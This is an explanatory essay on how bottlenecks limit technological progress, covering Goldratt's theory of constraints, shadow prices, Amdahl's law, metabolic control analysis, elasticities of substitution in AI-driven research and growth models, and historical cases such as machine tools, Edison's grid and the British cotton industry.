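# Shifting bottlenecks: what limits technological progress after one constraint is removed

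## What is a bottleneck, and why does removing one expose another?

A bottleneck is the stage or input that limits the output of a whole process. Expanding it would raise total output, while expanding the other stages or inputs would raise it little or not at all. Economists more often call it a binding constraint. Slack is the capacity in the other stages that goes unused because of the bottleneck. If a restaurant has forty tables but its kitchen can cook for only twenty of them, twenty tables are slack on a busy night, and adding a second dining room would not sell any more meals.

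Technological progress depends on many inputs, including ideas, instruments, computing power, trials, money and people willing to use the results. An invention tends to make one input easier to get and leave the others roughly unchanged. Progress speeds up until another input becomes the limit, and after that, more of the first input adds little. This old pattern matters more now that AI systems produce code, proofs and papers faster than people do, because how much that speeds up research as a whole depends on the other inputs research needs.

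Whether a shortage of one input limits total output depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Inputs are complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. A workshop with ten bicycle frames and twelve wheels can build six bicycles, and it could still build only six if it had a hundred frames. Inputs are substitutes when more of one can replace the other, as when a cook who runs out of butter fries in oil and the food loses a little flavour. Most pairs lie somewhere in between. Fertiliser, for example, can make up for poor soil, but only so far. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution.

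### A research programme with four stages

Take a programme whose staff can, each month, produce 4 ideas, run 10 experiments, validate 15 results (find out whether they are true or work) and get 20 results adopted. Suppose that every result has to pass through all four stages and that nothing fails on the way. Monthly output is then the smallest of the four numbers:

output = min(ideas, experiments, validation, adoption) = min(4, 10, 15, 20) = 4

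Now raise the stages to 1,000 a month, one after another.

| Change | Ideas | Experiments | Validation | Adoption | Output | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 4 | |
| More ideas | 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| More experiments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| More validation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 1.33 times |
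| More adoption | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 times |

Suppose a research programme produces four ideas a month and its laboratory can test ten. If the programme starts producing 1,000 ideas a month, a 250-fold increase, the number tested rises only 2.5 times, from four to ten, and the other 990 wait. The laboratory could always run only ten experiments a month, but that limit was hidden while the programme had too few ideas to reach it.

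How much each change raises output depends on when it is made. If the programme had begun by expanding validation, output would have stayed at 4. The gains also need not shrink as the work goes on. Expanding adoption has no effect when it comes first but multiplies output by fifty when it comes last, so the person who removes the final constraint will seem responsible for almost all of the improvement. Under Amdahl's law, a related rule from computing, speeding up one part of a job cannot shorten the whole job below the time that the other parts take.

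The assumption that nothing fails is generous, and without it a surplus of ideas is worth more if the programme can choose well among them. Suppose half of all ideas are duds. The programme starts with 2 good results a month from its 4 ideas. With 1,000 ideas and 10 experiments it gets 5, the same 2.5-fold gain as when nothing failed. But if somebody can pick out the duds with little effort before testing, all 10 experiments go to good ideas and output rises to 10, a fivefold gain. Output cannot rise further, because the programme can still run only 10 experiments a month.

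### Goldratt's theory of constraints

The physicist Eliyahu Goldratt made the best-known attempt to turn this arithmetic into a routine for managers. In the late 1970s a neighbour who ran a plant making chicken coops asked him for help with scheduling, and Goldratt wrote a program that quickly tripled the plant's output, according to *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007). He sold the software to large companies, but its schedules left some workers idle for part of the day. Managers judged workers by how busy they were, so the workers ignored the schedules and made parts that nobody needed. Goldratt and Jeff Cox wrote *The Goal* (1984) largely to get workers to follow the schedules. It became a best-selling novel about a plant manager who saves his factory by learning to look for its constraint.

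Goldratt defined a constraint as "anything that limits the performance of a system relative to its goal". Blackstone (2001), in *Theory of constraints*, notes that this is narrower than the ordinary use, in which a constraint is something that *might* limit a system. His example is a production line of six stations that can handle 15, 12, 18, 10, 14 and 15 items an hour. Customers buy 8 an hour, so demand is the constraint, and buying a faster machine for any station would waste money. If the firm hires a salesperson and demand rises to 12, output rises only to 10, because station 4 is now the constraint.

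Early editions of *The Goal* only implied the procedure for handling this. Later editions and Goldratt's 1990 writing set it out as five steps, and *The Process Of Change*, in A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, reproduces their wording. Here is how the steps apply to the research programme just after the number of ideas has risen to 1,000.

1. **Identify** the constraint. Untested ideas pile up outside the laboratory, so the constraint is experiments.
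2. **Exploit** it, which means getting the most from the capacity already there. If two of the ten monthly experiments repeat old work or fail through careless preparation, the laboratory can win those two back at almost no cost.
3. **Subordinate** everything else to it. The people who produce ideas slow down to what the laboratory can take, or spend their time choosing and preparing experiments.
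4. **Elevate** it, by paying for more capacity, such as a second laboratory.
5. **Repeat**. If the constraint has moved, go back to the first step, but "do not allow inertia to cause a system constraint".

Adding capacity comes fourth because it costs money and takes time, and once the new capacity arrives, the limit may be somewhere else. Pretorius observes in *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps* that managers' natural reaction is to spend money on a constraint straight away. Blackstone mentions a Texas cabinet maker, Kent Moore, that began pacing its factory by the constraint in 1989 and increased its sales from $6 million to $10 million within a year with the same 120 employees. This is a single firm with no comparison group, but it shows the sort of gain that the second and third steps are supposed to deliver before a firm buys new capacity.

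The warning about inertia is the part of the theory most relevant to technological change, and Goldratt's followers disagree about what it means. Some take it as a warning against complacency, where the firm enjoys its improvement and stops looking for the next limit. Pretorius favours the other reading, which he attributes to Goldratt himself, that people keep following rules that made sense under the old constraint. On Blackstone's production line, if the managers keep feeding in material at the pace of the market, now 12 an hour, while station 4 handles 10, two unfinished items pile up every hour. In the research programme, when there were 4 ideas a month, it made sense to test them all in the order they came in and to reward staff for each new one. At 1,000 a month, the same habits leave good ideas waiting in a queue that grows by 990 every month, and testing without choosing becomes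 a new limit.

Watson and colleagues define three kinds of constraint. A physical constraint is a resource with less capacity than demand requires, a market constraint is demand that falls short of capacity, and a policy constraint is a rule, formal or informal, that holds capacity down. A laboratory with too few microscopes has a physical constraint. If nobody wants its findings, it has a market constraint, and if its ethics committee meets only four times a year, it may well have a policy constraint. Goldratt thought policy constraints were by far the most common. He said that he very rarely found a true bottleneck on the shop floor, and usually found rules that had been logical when they were made but whose reasons no longer applied.

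Policy constraints also need a different remedy. Pretorius argues that exploiting and subordinating make sense only for physical and market constraints; a damaging rule should be replaced, because there is no point in arranging the rest of the organisation around it. A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints allows an exception for rules imposed from outside, for example by a government, which a firm may have to make the best of. Pretorius also treats policy constraints as inherently flawed, which seems too sweeping for research. A rule requiring a second, independent experiment before publication lowers output but may be the reason people can trust the results.

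Watson and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the routine, cite a review of published cases in which throughput or revenue rose by an average of 63% across 22 observations, excluding one firm that reported 600%. Lead times from order to delivery fell by 70% across 32 observations. These samples are small, and because companies chose which results to disclose, failures are less likely to be included. One failure did become public when M&M Mars sued the company that sold Goldratt's software, arguing that the seller should have known it was wrong for the plant. Studies comparing the method with just-in-time production, in which each stage makes parts only as the next one needs them, disagree about which yields more. By 2003 fewer than 5% of American factories relied on the theory to drive their improvements. This evidence concerns whether managers gain by adopting the routine. It doesn't affect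 the rule that the stage with the least capacity sets the output of a chain, which is arithmetic and holds wherever the stages form a chain.

### What one more unit is worth

The shadow price of an input is how much one more unit of it would add to output. In the research programme, an extra idea initially has a shadow price of one result a month, and an extra experiment has a shadow price of zero. Once ideas reach 1,000, an extra idea adds nothing and an extra experiment adds one result a month. A slack input always has a shadow price of zero because the process already has more of it than it uses.

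In less rigid systems, several inputs can have a positive shadow price at once. Van Roy and Mason, in *Duality*, describe a factory that makes cars and trucks and has limited capacity for metal stamping, engine assembly, car assembly and truck assembly. Its most profitable plan is to make about 20,400 cars and 6,500 trucks, for a profit of $77.3 million. This uses all the stamping and engine capacity but leaves about a tenth of the car assembly line and more than half of the truck line idle, so extra capacity on either line would not increase profit. One percent more stamping capacity would add $681,000 to profit, and one percent more engine capacity would add $92,000. Either increase would help because the factory can adjust its mix of cars, which each need more stamping capacity, and trucks, which each need more engine capacity.

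These prices hold only for small changes, and the limits can be found by solving the factory's equations. A 1% increase in stamping capacity is worth more than seven times as much as a 1% increase in engine assembly capacity, but only for the first 5.5%. After that, the car line is full and more stamping adds nothing. Engine capacity keeps its lower value until it has grown by about 33%, when the truck line fills up. The total gains are therefore fairly close, at about $3.8 million for stamping and $3.0 million for engines. A high shadow price shows where to spend the next dollar, but it is a poor guide to how much a large improvement in that input would bring.

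Shadow prices also help to distinguish three terms that people confuse. An input is *scarce* when there is less of it than the rest of the process could use. Ten experiments a month are enough for four ideas but not for a thousand. An input is *expensive* when it costs a lot to buy. Adoption might take up most of the programme's budget, but a twenty-first adoption would still add nothing while output is 4. An input is *important* when the process would fail without it. Output falls to zero without validation, but adding more validation at the start doesn't raise output either. *Linear Programming Notes VI*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a diet in which every food with vitamin C contains as much vitamin E, and the eater needs only half as much E as C. Anyone who gets enough C has more than enough E, and should pay nothing for a vitamin E pill even though the vitamin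 is essential.

The zero gain from improving a single stage can mislead in two ways. First, when two complementary stages are level, say ideas and experiments both at 10, an eleventh idea or an eleventh experiment adds nothing alone, but the programme gains if it gets both. Second, some slack is useful because machines break down and workers fall ill. The stations ahead of a bottleneck need spare speed to catch up afterwards, or the bottleneck will run out of material. Blackstone calls this protective capacity. If his firm speeds up station 4 from 10 to 12 items an hour, it also has to speed up station 2, which can handle exactly 12 and would have no speed to spare.

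### Where research differs from a factory

Goldratt did not think that a production method would work in every setting. *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2009), his article, describes how Hitachi Tool Engineering tried to adopt lean production, the method developed at Toyota, in a setting that did not suit it. The article also states the limits of Goldratt's own solution. The factory model of bottlenecks fits research less well than it fits toolmaking.

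The straight chain leaves out feedback. An experiment that tests one idea often suggests another, so a laboratory with spare time can use it to look for ideas. Suppose the programme has its original 4 ideas and 10 experiments a month, and every three exploratory experiments yield one new idea, which then needs an experiment of its own. The best split is 4.5 exploratory experiments a month, which yield 1.5 ideas, and 5.5 experiments to test the 5.5 ideas the programme now has. Output rises from 4 to 5.5 results a month. Ideas and experiments now both limit output. An extra experiment adds a quarter of a result, up from nothing in the straight chain, and an extra idea adds three quarters of a result, down from a whole one.

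Research inputs can also replace one another more than stations on a production line can. A good theory makes some experiments unnecessary, a simulation can replace some laboratory work, and cheap, plentiful measurements sometimes make up for a crude hypothesis. Where such replacement is possible, a research programme could achieve more than the capacity of its smallest stage suggests, once its staff rearrange the work. The scope for replacement varies by field, and much of the disagreement about AI's effect on research is about how large that scope is.

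There may also be no single bottleneck. A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints points out that a factory with several product lines contains several chains, each with its own weakest link, and all of these links limit output at the same time. A scientific field contains hundreds of projects. One group can lack ideas while the group next door is waiting for a microscope, so a claim about "the" bottleneck in biology applies to most projects at best. A factory can also locate its constraint by watching the same operation thousands of times. Projects are usually one-off, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge in discussing the theory's extension to project management, so a manager has less chance to learn from repetition and adjust.

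The hardest difference is that research has no fixed goal. Pretorius says that the goal of the system and a way to measure progress towards it must be settled before the five steps can begin, because without a goal nothing counts as a constraint. Blackstone can take the goal of a business to be making money, now and in the future, but the findings of research change what people think is worth pursuing. Suppose that the programme, with its 1,000 ideas and 10 experiments, starts to require results that will still stand in ten years, and that each of these takes three rounds of validation instead of one. Its capacity of 15 validations a month now covers only 5 results. Validation has become the bottleneck and output has halved, although no stage has lost any capacity.

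## How can one tell which constraint binds, and what is removing it worth?

The four stages of the research programme worked on different ideas at the same time, so the slowest stage limited the output. Within a single project, the steps usually follow one another and their times add up. Speeding up any step then shortens the project, and the gain depends on that step's share of the original total time.

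Suppose a project takes ten months, with six spent thinking (reading, planning, analysing and writing) and four spent running experiments. If thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.6 months, the experiments still take four, and the project finishes in 4.6 months, which is 2.17 times faster. If thinking took no time at all, the project would still need four months, so it can never become more than 2.5 times faster. When a fraction p of the time goes on work that becomes s times faster,

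speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the time that stays the same, and p/s is the time the sped-up part still takes. After the tenfold improvement, making thinking instant would save only another 0.6 months, while doubling the speed of the experiments would save two months.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, although the formula doesn't appear in Gene Amdahl's *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967). Amdahl, who worked at IBM, was defending single-processor computers against proposals to join many processors together. He reported that about 40% of executed instructions went on "housekeeping", or managing data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping apparently had to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve it but was unlikely to cut it to a third. That would leave between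 13% and 20% of the work in sequence, so he put the maximum speed-up at five to seven times, however many processors shared the rest.

Twenty-one years later a team at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors. Under Amdahl's law, a program with just 1% of its work in sequence should run only 91 times faster on it. Yet Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times for three simulations, of stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. His explanation was that nobody buys a bigger computer to run the same problem. People choose a finer grid or more time steps and let the run take about as long as before. Loading the program and similar chores take the same time whatever the size of the problem, so nearly all the extra work is work that the processors can share. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and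 asked how long one processor would need for the enlarged job:

scaled speed-up = (1 − p) + p × s

where p is now the fraction of time that the shared work takes on the new machine. In the ten-month project, researchers who still spend six months thinking, at ten times the speed, get through what used to be 60 months of thinking. With the four months of experiments, the whole job would once have taken 64 months, so they are working 6.4 times faster. The two formulas agree about this larger job. Thinking would have taken 94% of it at the old speed, and Amdahl's formula with that figure also gives 6.4.

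How much a research team gains therefore depends on what it does with the time it saves. The figure of 6.4 measures the amount of work done, though, and ten times as much thought about the same experiments may produce a much better design or only a longer paper. Gustafson's result also holds only if the other work stays the same size as the job grows. That was true of loading a program, but more thinking usually leads to more experiments. If the experiments grew in proportion to the thinking, the team's gain would fall back to 2.17.

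### Control is usually shared

A control coefficient is the percentage by which total output rises when one stage becomes 1% faster. Thinking takes 60% of the original project, so its coefficient is 0.60 and the experiments' coefficient is 0.40. Once thinking is ten times faster, it takes 0.6 of the project's 4.6 months. Its coefficient falls to 0.13 and the experiments' coefficient rises to 0.87, even though the experiments haven't changed.

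The idea comes from biochemistry. A cell makes many substances through a chain of reactions, each driven by its own enzyme, and biochemists had long argued about which enzyme determines the overall rate. In *The Control of Flux*, Kacser and Burns (1973) replaced that question with a measurement of each enzyme's effect. An enzyme's coefficient is the percentage change in the flow through the chain divided by the small percentage change in the amount of enzyme that caused it. They showed with a thought experiment that the coefficients in a chain must sum to one. If every enzyme increases by 1%, every reaction runs 1% faster, the substances in between stay in balance, and the flow rises by exactly 1%. Because the changes are small, that 1% is the sum of what each enzyme would have added alone.

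At most one step in a simple chain can therefore have a control coefficient close to one, and quite possibly none does. A control coefficient is a shadow price expressed in percentages. The research programme with 4 ideas and 10 experiments a month was an extreme case, with a coefficient of one for ideas and zero for everything else. The factory that made cars and trucks was less extreme, with coefficients of 0.88 for stamping capacity and 0.12 for engine capacity.

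In living cells, control turned out to be spread widely. One of Kacser and Burns's colleagues grew a bread mould with two kinds of nuclei, one of which had a broken gene for a particular enzyme, and varied the mixture to lower that enzyme gradually. He tested three enzymes in the chain that makes the amino acid arginine. Removing any of them stopped production, but at normal levels each had only a small coefficient. Comments added to a 1995 reprint of the article list later experiments on yeast, rat liver and bacteria, with coefficients between 0 and 0.8, mostly towards the low end. *50 Years of metabolic control analysis* (Sauro, 2024) reports that Kacser said his interest began when he learned that the mould could lose 95% of an enzyme and look virtually unchanged.

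As a result, almost every enzyme appears to be "in excess" when tested alone. Organisations can misjudge their departments in the same way. If ten departments each have a coefficient of 0.1, cutting any one of them by 10% reduces output by about 1%, which may be too little to notice, but cutting all ten by 10% reduces it by 10%.

The coefficients sum to one only if increasing every input by 1% raises output by 1%. In research the sum may be below one, because with twice as many teams and twice as much equipment, two teams will sometimes make the same discovery. Even a balanced 1% increase in all inputs then raises output by less than 1%.

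### The elasticity of substitution

Amdahl's law takes for granted that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice people can often use more of one input to save on another, and economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for AI research, where K is computing power for research, L is thinking (by people or machines) and γ is the weight on computing:

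F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ measures how readily a firm switches between computing and thinking. If thinking becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, a firm that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of computing to thinking by σ%. At σ = 0 the firm can't switch at all, and the formula reduces to the rule that the scarcest input sets the output. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Above 1, the firm could produce something with only one input.

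Give the inputs equal weights and start both at 1, so that output is also 1, and then increase only one of them.

| σ | Output when one input grows 10 times | 1,000 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 32 | no cap |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | no cap |

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term for the growing input shrinks towards zero, leaving only the other term. Output therefore approaches a cap of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0.5, with each weight equal to that step's share of the time.

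Whitfill and Wu explain why the argument about automated AI research depends on σ. If an AI system did all the thinking in AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same, better algorithms would let those chips run more copies of the system, and the extra copies would find still better algorithms. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort however many copies there are. Runaway progress would then require each advance to make the next so much easier to find that a constant number of human researchers would have caused it anyway, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, there is no such cap, and the outcome depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. People who agree about what AI systems will be able to do can therefore disagree about what would follow. Using data from four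 AI firms, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 with one model and about zero with another.

The σ = 1 threshold matters for whether growth can accelerate forever, but it matters less for the next few years. At σ = 0.8, research could still become 16 times faster before reaching its cap, and at σ = 0.9 it could become 512 times faster.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same function to whole economies, with hundreds of tasks in place of two inputs. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine it with William Baumol's observation, known as the cost disease, that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of what people spend. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard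 to improve".

In their model, people do every task until a machine takes it over, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Automating another task raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but the falling price of what machines already make lowers it. In one simulation, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The economy grows at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two thirds of all income even when they have almost no tasks left, because those tasks are essential and only people can do them.

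Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) test this picture against American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Some of their evidence comes from the share of income that businesses pay for the use of computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have switched to it so heavily that its share of income rose. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 would produce this fall. The earlier rise fits only if businesses were then finding new tasks for computers faster than the price of the old tasks fell.

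The income share also gives a rough value for removing the constraint. In a competitive market, an input's income share equals its control coefficient, and making that input unlimited multiplies output by (1 − share)^(−σ/(1−σ)). With a share of 3%, unlimited computing power would make the economy only 1.3% richer at σ = 0.3, 3.1% richer at σ = 0.5 and 13% richer at σ = 0.8.

They are tiny because the calculation keeps computers on the tasks they do today, but Jones and Tonetti find that this assumption does not fit the past. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 (growth in output beyond what extra labour and capital explain) would not have happened. The figure depends on a list of when machines took over each task, compiled by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call that measurement heroic.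 The exact number is harder to believe than the general result, which is that machines have added most to growth by taking over new tasks, where they improve faster than the people they replace.

They therefore forecast that annual growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income in their model becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test, however fast computers calculate, and that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) endorses this reading.

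Others think the delay will be much shorter. The fastest path that Jones and Tonetti consider has growth of 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then because they think automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight that economists place on weak links. But someone who accepts an elasticity (σ) of 0.3 can still expect explosive growth if they think machines will soon take over every link. σ determines how much the last unautomated tasks hold back the rest, but not how long those tasks will stay unautomated.

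### Does σ stay the same?

The function has a constant elasticity because that makes the mathematics manageable. In real production, how easily one input can replace another depends on the available methods.

Suppose a laboratory has two ways of getting a result. The old method takes one unit of thinking and one experiment. The new one takes four units of thinking, mostly spent on simulation, but only half an experiment. With 10 units of thinking and 10 experiments a month, the laboratory uses the old method and gets 10 results. If it had only that method, more thinking would add nothing. With both, it can shift gradually to the new method as thinking becomes more plentiful, gaining one result for every seven extra units. At 80 units it gets 20 results from the same 10 experiments, and further thinking adds nothing. An economist who measured σ in this laboratory would find substitution between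 thinking and experiments up to that point and none beyond it, although neither method allows any substitution by itself.

Jones and Tonetti's model has the same structure. Their σ of 0.3 measures how well one task substitutes for another while machines and people keep their present tasks. The elasticity between capital and labour is higher, because businesses also move tasks from people to machines when wages rise. Estimates of this broader elasticity from American and other data range from 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ. An elasticity measured over a period too short for businesses to reassign tasks will therefore usually be too low for a forecast covering decades.

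The error can also go the other way, because data from the middle of a temporary period of rapid progress would make the inputs look far more replaceable than they are. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI developer that needs two kinds of algorithm and whose AI is good at improving only one of them. The total computing needed is the sum of what the two algorithms use, just as the times add up in Amdahl's law. Progress is rapid at first, because the algorithm that the AI improves uses much of the total. As its share shrinks, further improvements hardly affect the total, and the "growth spurt" ends unless the AI learns to improve the other algorithm too. A spurt can also end because there is little left to gain. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

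A fixed σ therefore describes moderate changes reasonably well while methods stay the same. Applying it to a thousandfold increase in thinking assumes that nobody will invent new ways of working in response and that current ones will not run out.

### Signs of a binding constraint

Managers and policymakers rarely know σ or the control coefficients, so they look for symptoms. A queue is the most visible symptom, but the longest queue need not be at the stage that limits output. If 20 ideas a month arrive at a screening committee that can handle 12, and the laboratory after it can test 10, the committee's backlog grows by eight a month and the laboratory's by only two. The laboratory still limits output, so a faster committee would only move ideas from its own queue to the laboratory's. Some demand also never appears in a queue, because people who expect a long wait don't apply.

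Idle capacity is a better guide to what isn't binding, but averages can hide periods of peak demand. A supercomputer that is idle for 30% of the year can still delay every group if they all need it in the month before a deadline. A busy stage isn't necessarily a bottleneck either, as the workers who ignored Goldratt's schedules showed.

Prices are more informative, because buyers will pay a lot for an input only if more of it would be worth a lot to them. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a firm minimizes its costs, each input's share of its budget equals that input's control coefficient, provided that doubling all the inputs would double the output. If the firm misjudges what its inputs contribute, its budget shares will reflect that mistake. Some constraints have no price, such as the months a laboratory waits for ethical approval. A high price may also reflect the seller's market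 power. Whitfill and Wu warn of this in their own data, since Nvidia sells a huge fraction of AI chips.

The economists Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco built a method on reading such signs. Their *Growth Diagnostics* (2005) responded to the long lists of reforms that advisers gave poor countries. It suggested finding the few constraints that most hold back private investment and starting with those. The first step is to ask whether investment is low because finance is expensive or because projects earn too little. If finance is the constraint, interest rates should be high, and firms should invest more whenever foreign money becomes available. If low returns are the constraint, banks have money to lend at low rates but few firms want it. The economists judged that Brazil was short of finance and El Salvador was short of profitable projects. Extra savings would thus have raised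 investment in Brazil but mostly stayed in the banks in El Salvador. If returns are low, the next step is to ask why, for instance because workers lack schooling, roads are poor, or taxes and corruption take the profits.

The method relies on prices, and the price of something scarce can be low when something else it depends on is also missing. Engineers' pay may be low, for example, because the electricity supply is too unreliable for the modern factories that would employ them, even if the country has too few engineers to run such factories. Training more engineers would then achieve nothing by itself, and improving the electricity supply would achieve little, so neither appears scarce when examined separately.

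The most direct test is to change one input slightly and watch the output, as Kacser and Burns did. This test would have prevented a mistake that persists in nearly all biochemistry textbooks, which name three enzymes as the rate-limiting steps in the breakdown of sugar, partly because the cell regulates them so strongly. *The return of metabolism*, a recent review, calls this inference erroneous, because regulation tends to cancel the effect of a change in an enzyme and so reduces the enzyme's control over the flow. The change has to be small. If cutting an enzyme from 100% to 1% makes the flow collapse, the cell can't do without that enzyme, but the result doesn't measure the enzyme's control at either level.

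Outside a laboratory, the effect of a 1% change usually disappears in ordinary variation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give their teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be informative but expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. The answers might well show which input matters more now, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether there is a cap. With equal weights, doubling one input raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish these cases.

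## Do bottlenecks call forth the inventions that remove them?

A firm that finds its binding constraint has a reason to remove it, and if existing equipment can't do the job, somebody may invent something that can. If this happened reliably and quickly, bottlenecks would matter little in the long run. Inventors have responded to many bottlenecks, but some of their efforts took decades to succeed.

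### Rosenberg's focusing devices

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969) pointed out in *The Direction of Technological Change* that the profit motive alone doesn't explain why engineers work on one problem rather than another, because a firm gains from any cut in its costs, whether it saves labour, fuel or metal. He argued that most firms search close to what they already do and work on whatever restricts them most. When one step in a linked process speeds up, everyone in the workshop can see that the next step is too slow, and the firm can't get the full benefit until somebody speeds that step up too. Rosenberg called anything that directs inventors' attention in this way a focusing device.

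His main example comes from machine tools. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates showed a lathe in Paris with cutting tools made of a new alloy steel that stayed hard at high temperatures. The lathe made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing lathes couldn't run that fast or withstand the strain, so over the next decade manufacturers redesigned them with heavier beds and stronger feeds. To change a lathe's speed, they also replaced primitive pulleys with gears that a worker could shift by lever, a bigger improvement than the new steel required. Milling machines had the opposite problem, because they were stronger than their cutters. The Cincinnati Milling Machine Company responded with a cutter that removed 50% more metal per horsepower.

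Sometimes a bottleneck leads one industry to adopt an invention that already exists in another. In the 1890s, bicycle makers began to use a tool that shaped the outside of a wheel hub faster than their drills could bore the inside. Their drilling caught up when they adopted a drill that gun makers had already used, with a channel that carried oil to its tip.

Rosenberg thought strikes and interrupted supplies could focus attention too. William Fairbairn developed a riveting machine when a boilermakers' strike stopped part of his Manchester works. By his account, two men and a boy could then fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed by hand in a twelve-hour day, which is 16 times as many per hour of labour. People who met a problem in a machine shop could often fix it themselves. Farming produced fewer inventions of this kind, and Rosenberg suggested this was partly because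 farmers could see the problem but lacked the training to solve it.

### Hughes's reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes described the same kind of imbalance with a military term, "reverse salient", which means a part of a battle line that has fallen behind the rest. Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008) explain in *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap* that Hughes used the term for any component that lags behind an advancing technical system and holds the system back. The component can also be an organisation. Other researchers have applied the term to the bodies that managed music copyright in Japan and Korea, which slowed the spread of music on mobile phones.

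Hughes's best-known case is Thomas Edison's direct-current electricity network. Power equals voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. Edison supplied electricity at low voltage, which required large currents, so he had to accept heavy losses or buy thick copper wires. Neither was affordable over long distances. Doubling the voltage would have cut the loss to a quarter for the same power, but customers' lamps needed low voltage, and engineers had no cheap way to raise and lower the voltage of direct current.

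Edison tried to repair his direct-current system by using three wires instead of two, arranging the generators differently and adding storage batteries. These changes helped, but long-distance supply remained too expensive. Alternating current solved the problem because transformers can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it near the customer, and it replaced Edison's system. People can identify a bottleneck without knowing which technology will remove it. An investor could have correctly seen that distribution was limiting direct current and still lost money by backing better batteries.

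A lagging component isn't always a constraint. Dedehayir and Mäkinen compared PC games with processors and graphics chips from 1996 to 2006. They found that the games lagged behind both throughout and treated them as the reverse salient. But game studios have good reason to write for the machines most customers already own, so the gap alone doesn't show that games held computers back.

### The cotton sequence

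The British cotton industry is the standard example of one bottleneck leading to another. To make cotton cloth, workers remove the seeds from raw cotton, comb the fibres, spin them into yarn, weave the yarn and bleach the cloth. In the usual account, each major invention sped up one of these stages and left another too slow to keep pace.

In 1733, John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the crosswise thread (the weft) across the loom by pulling a cord. Textbooks credit it with doubling a weaver's output. Kay had no obvious imbalance to correct, since neither cheaper yarn nor faster finishing had put new pressure on weavers.

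**Spinning, 1760s and 1770s.** Spinners worked at home on wheels that made one thread at a time, and they supposedly could not keep up with the faster looms. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, let one person work several spindles, but its soft yarn suited only the weft. Richard Arkwright's water frame (1769) made stronger yarn for the warp, the lengthwise threads, for which Lancashire weavers had mostly used linen. Samuel Crompton's mule (1779) combined features of both machines and could spin finer yarn. The textile historian Harold Catling estimated that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took an Indian hand spinner more than 50,000 hours, an early mule about 2,000 and a power-assisted mule of the 1790s about 300. The evidence that yarn was short before the jenny is weaker, because historians have no reliable series of spinners' wages.

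Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, recalled a conversation in 1784 with some men from Manchester, who predicted that once Arkwright's patent expired, mills would spin more cotton than anyone could find workers to weave. Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785. His account is direct testimony that a bottleneck prompted an invention, although the bottleneck was still a forecast and he told the story years later. His loom worked poorly, and Richard Roberts produced an effective one only in the 1820s. Until then, manufacturers mainly hired more hand weavers to use the extra yarn. In 1813, Britain had about 2,400 power looms and roughly 200,000 hand weavers.

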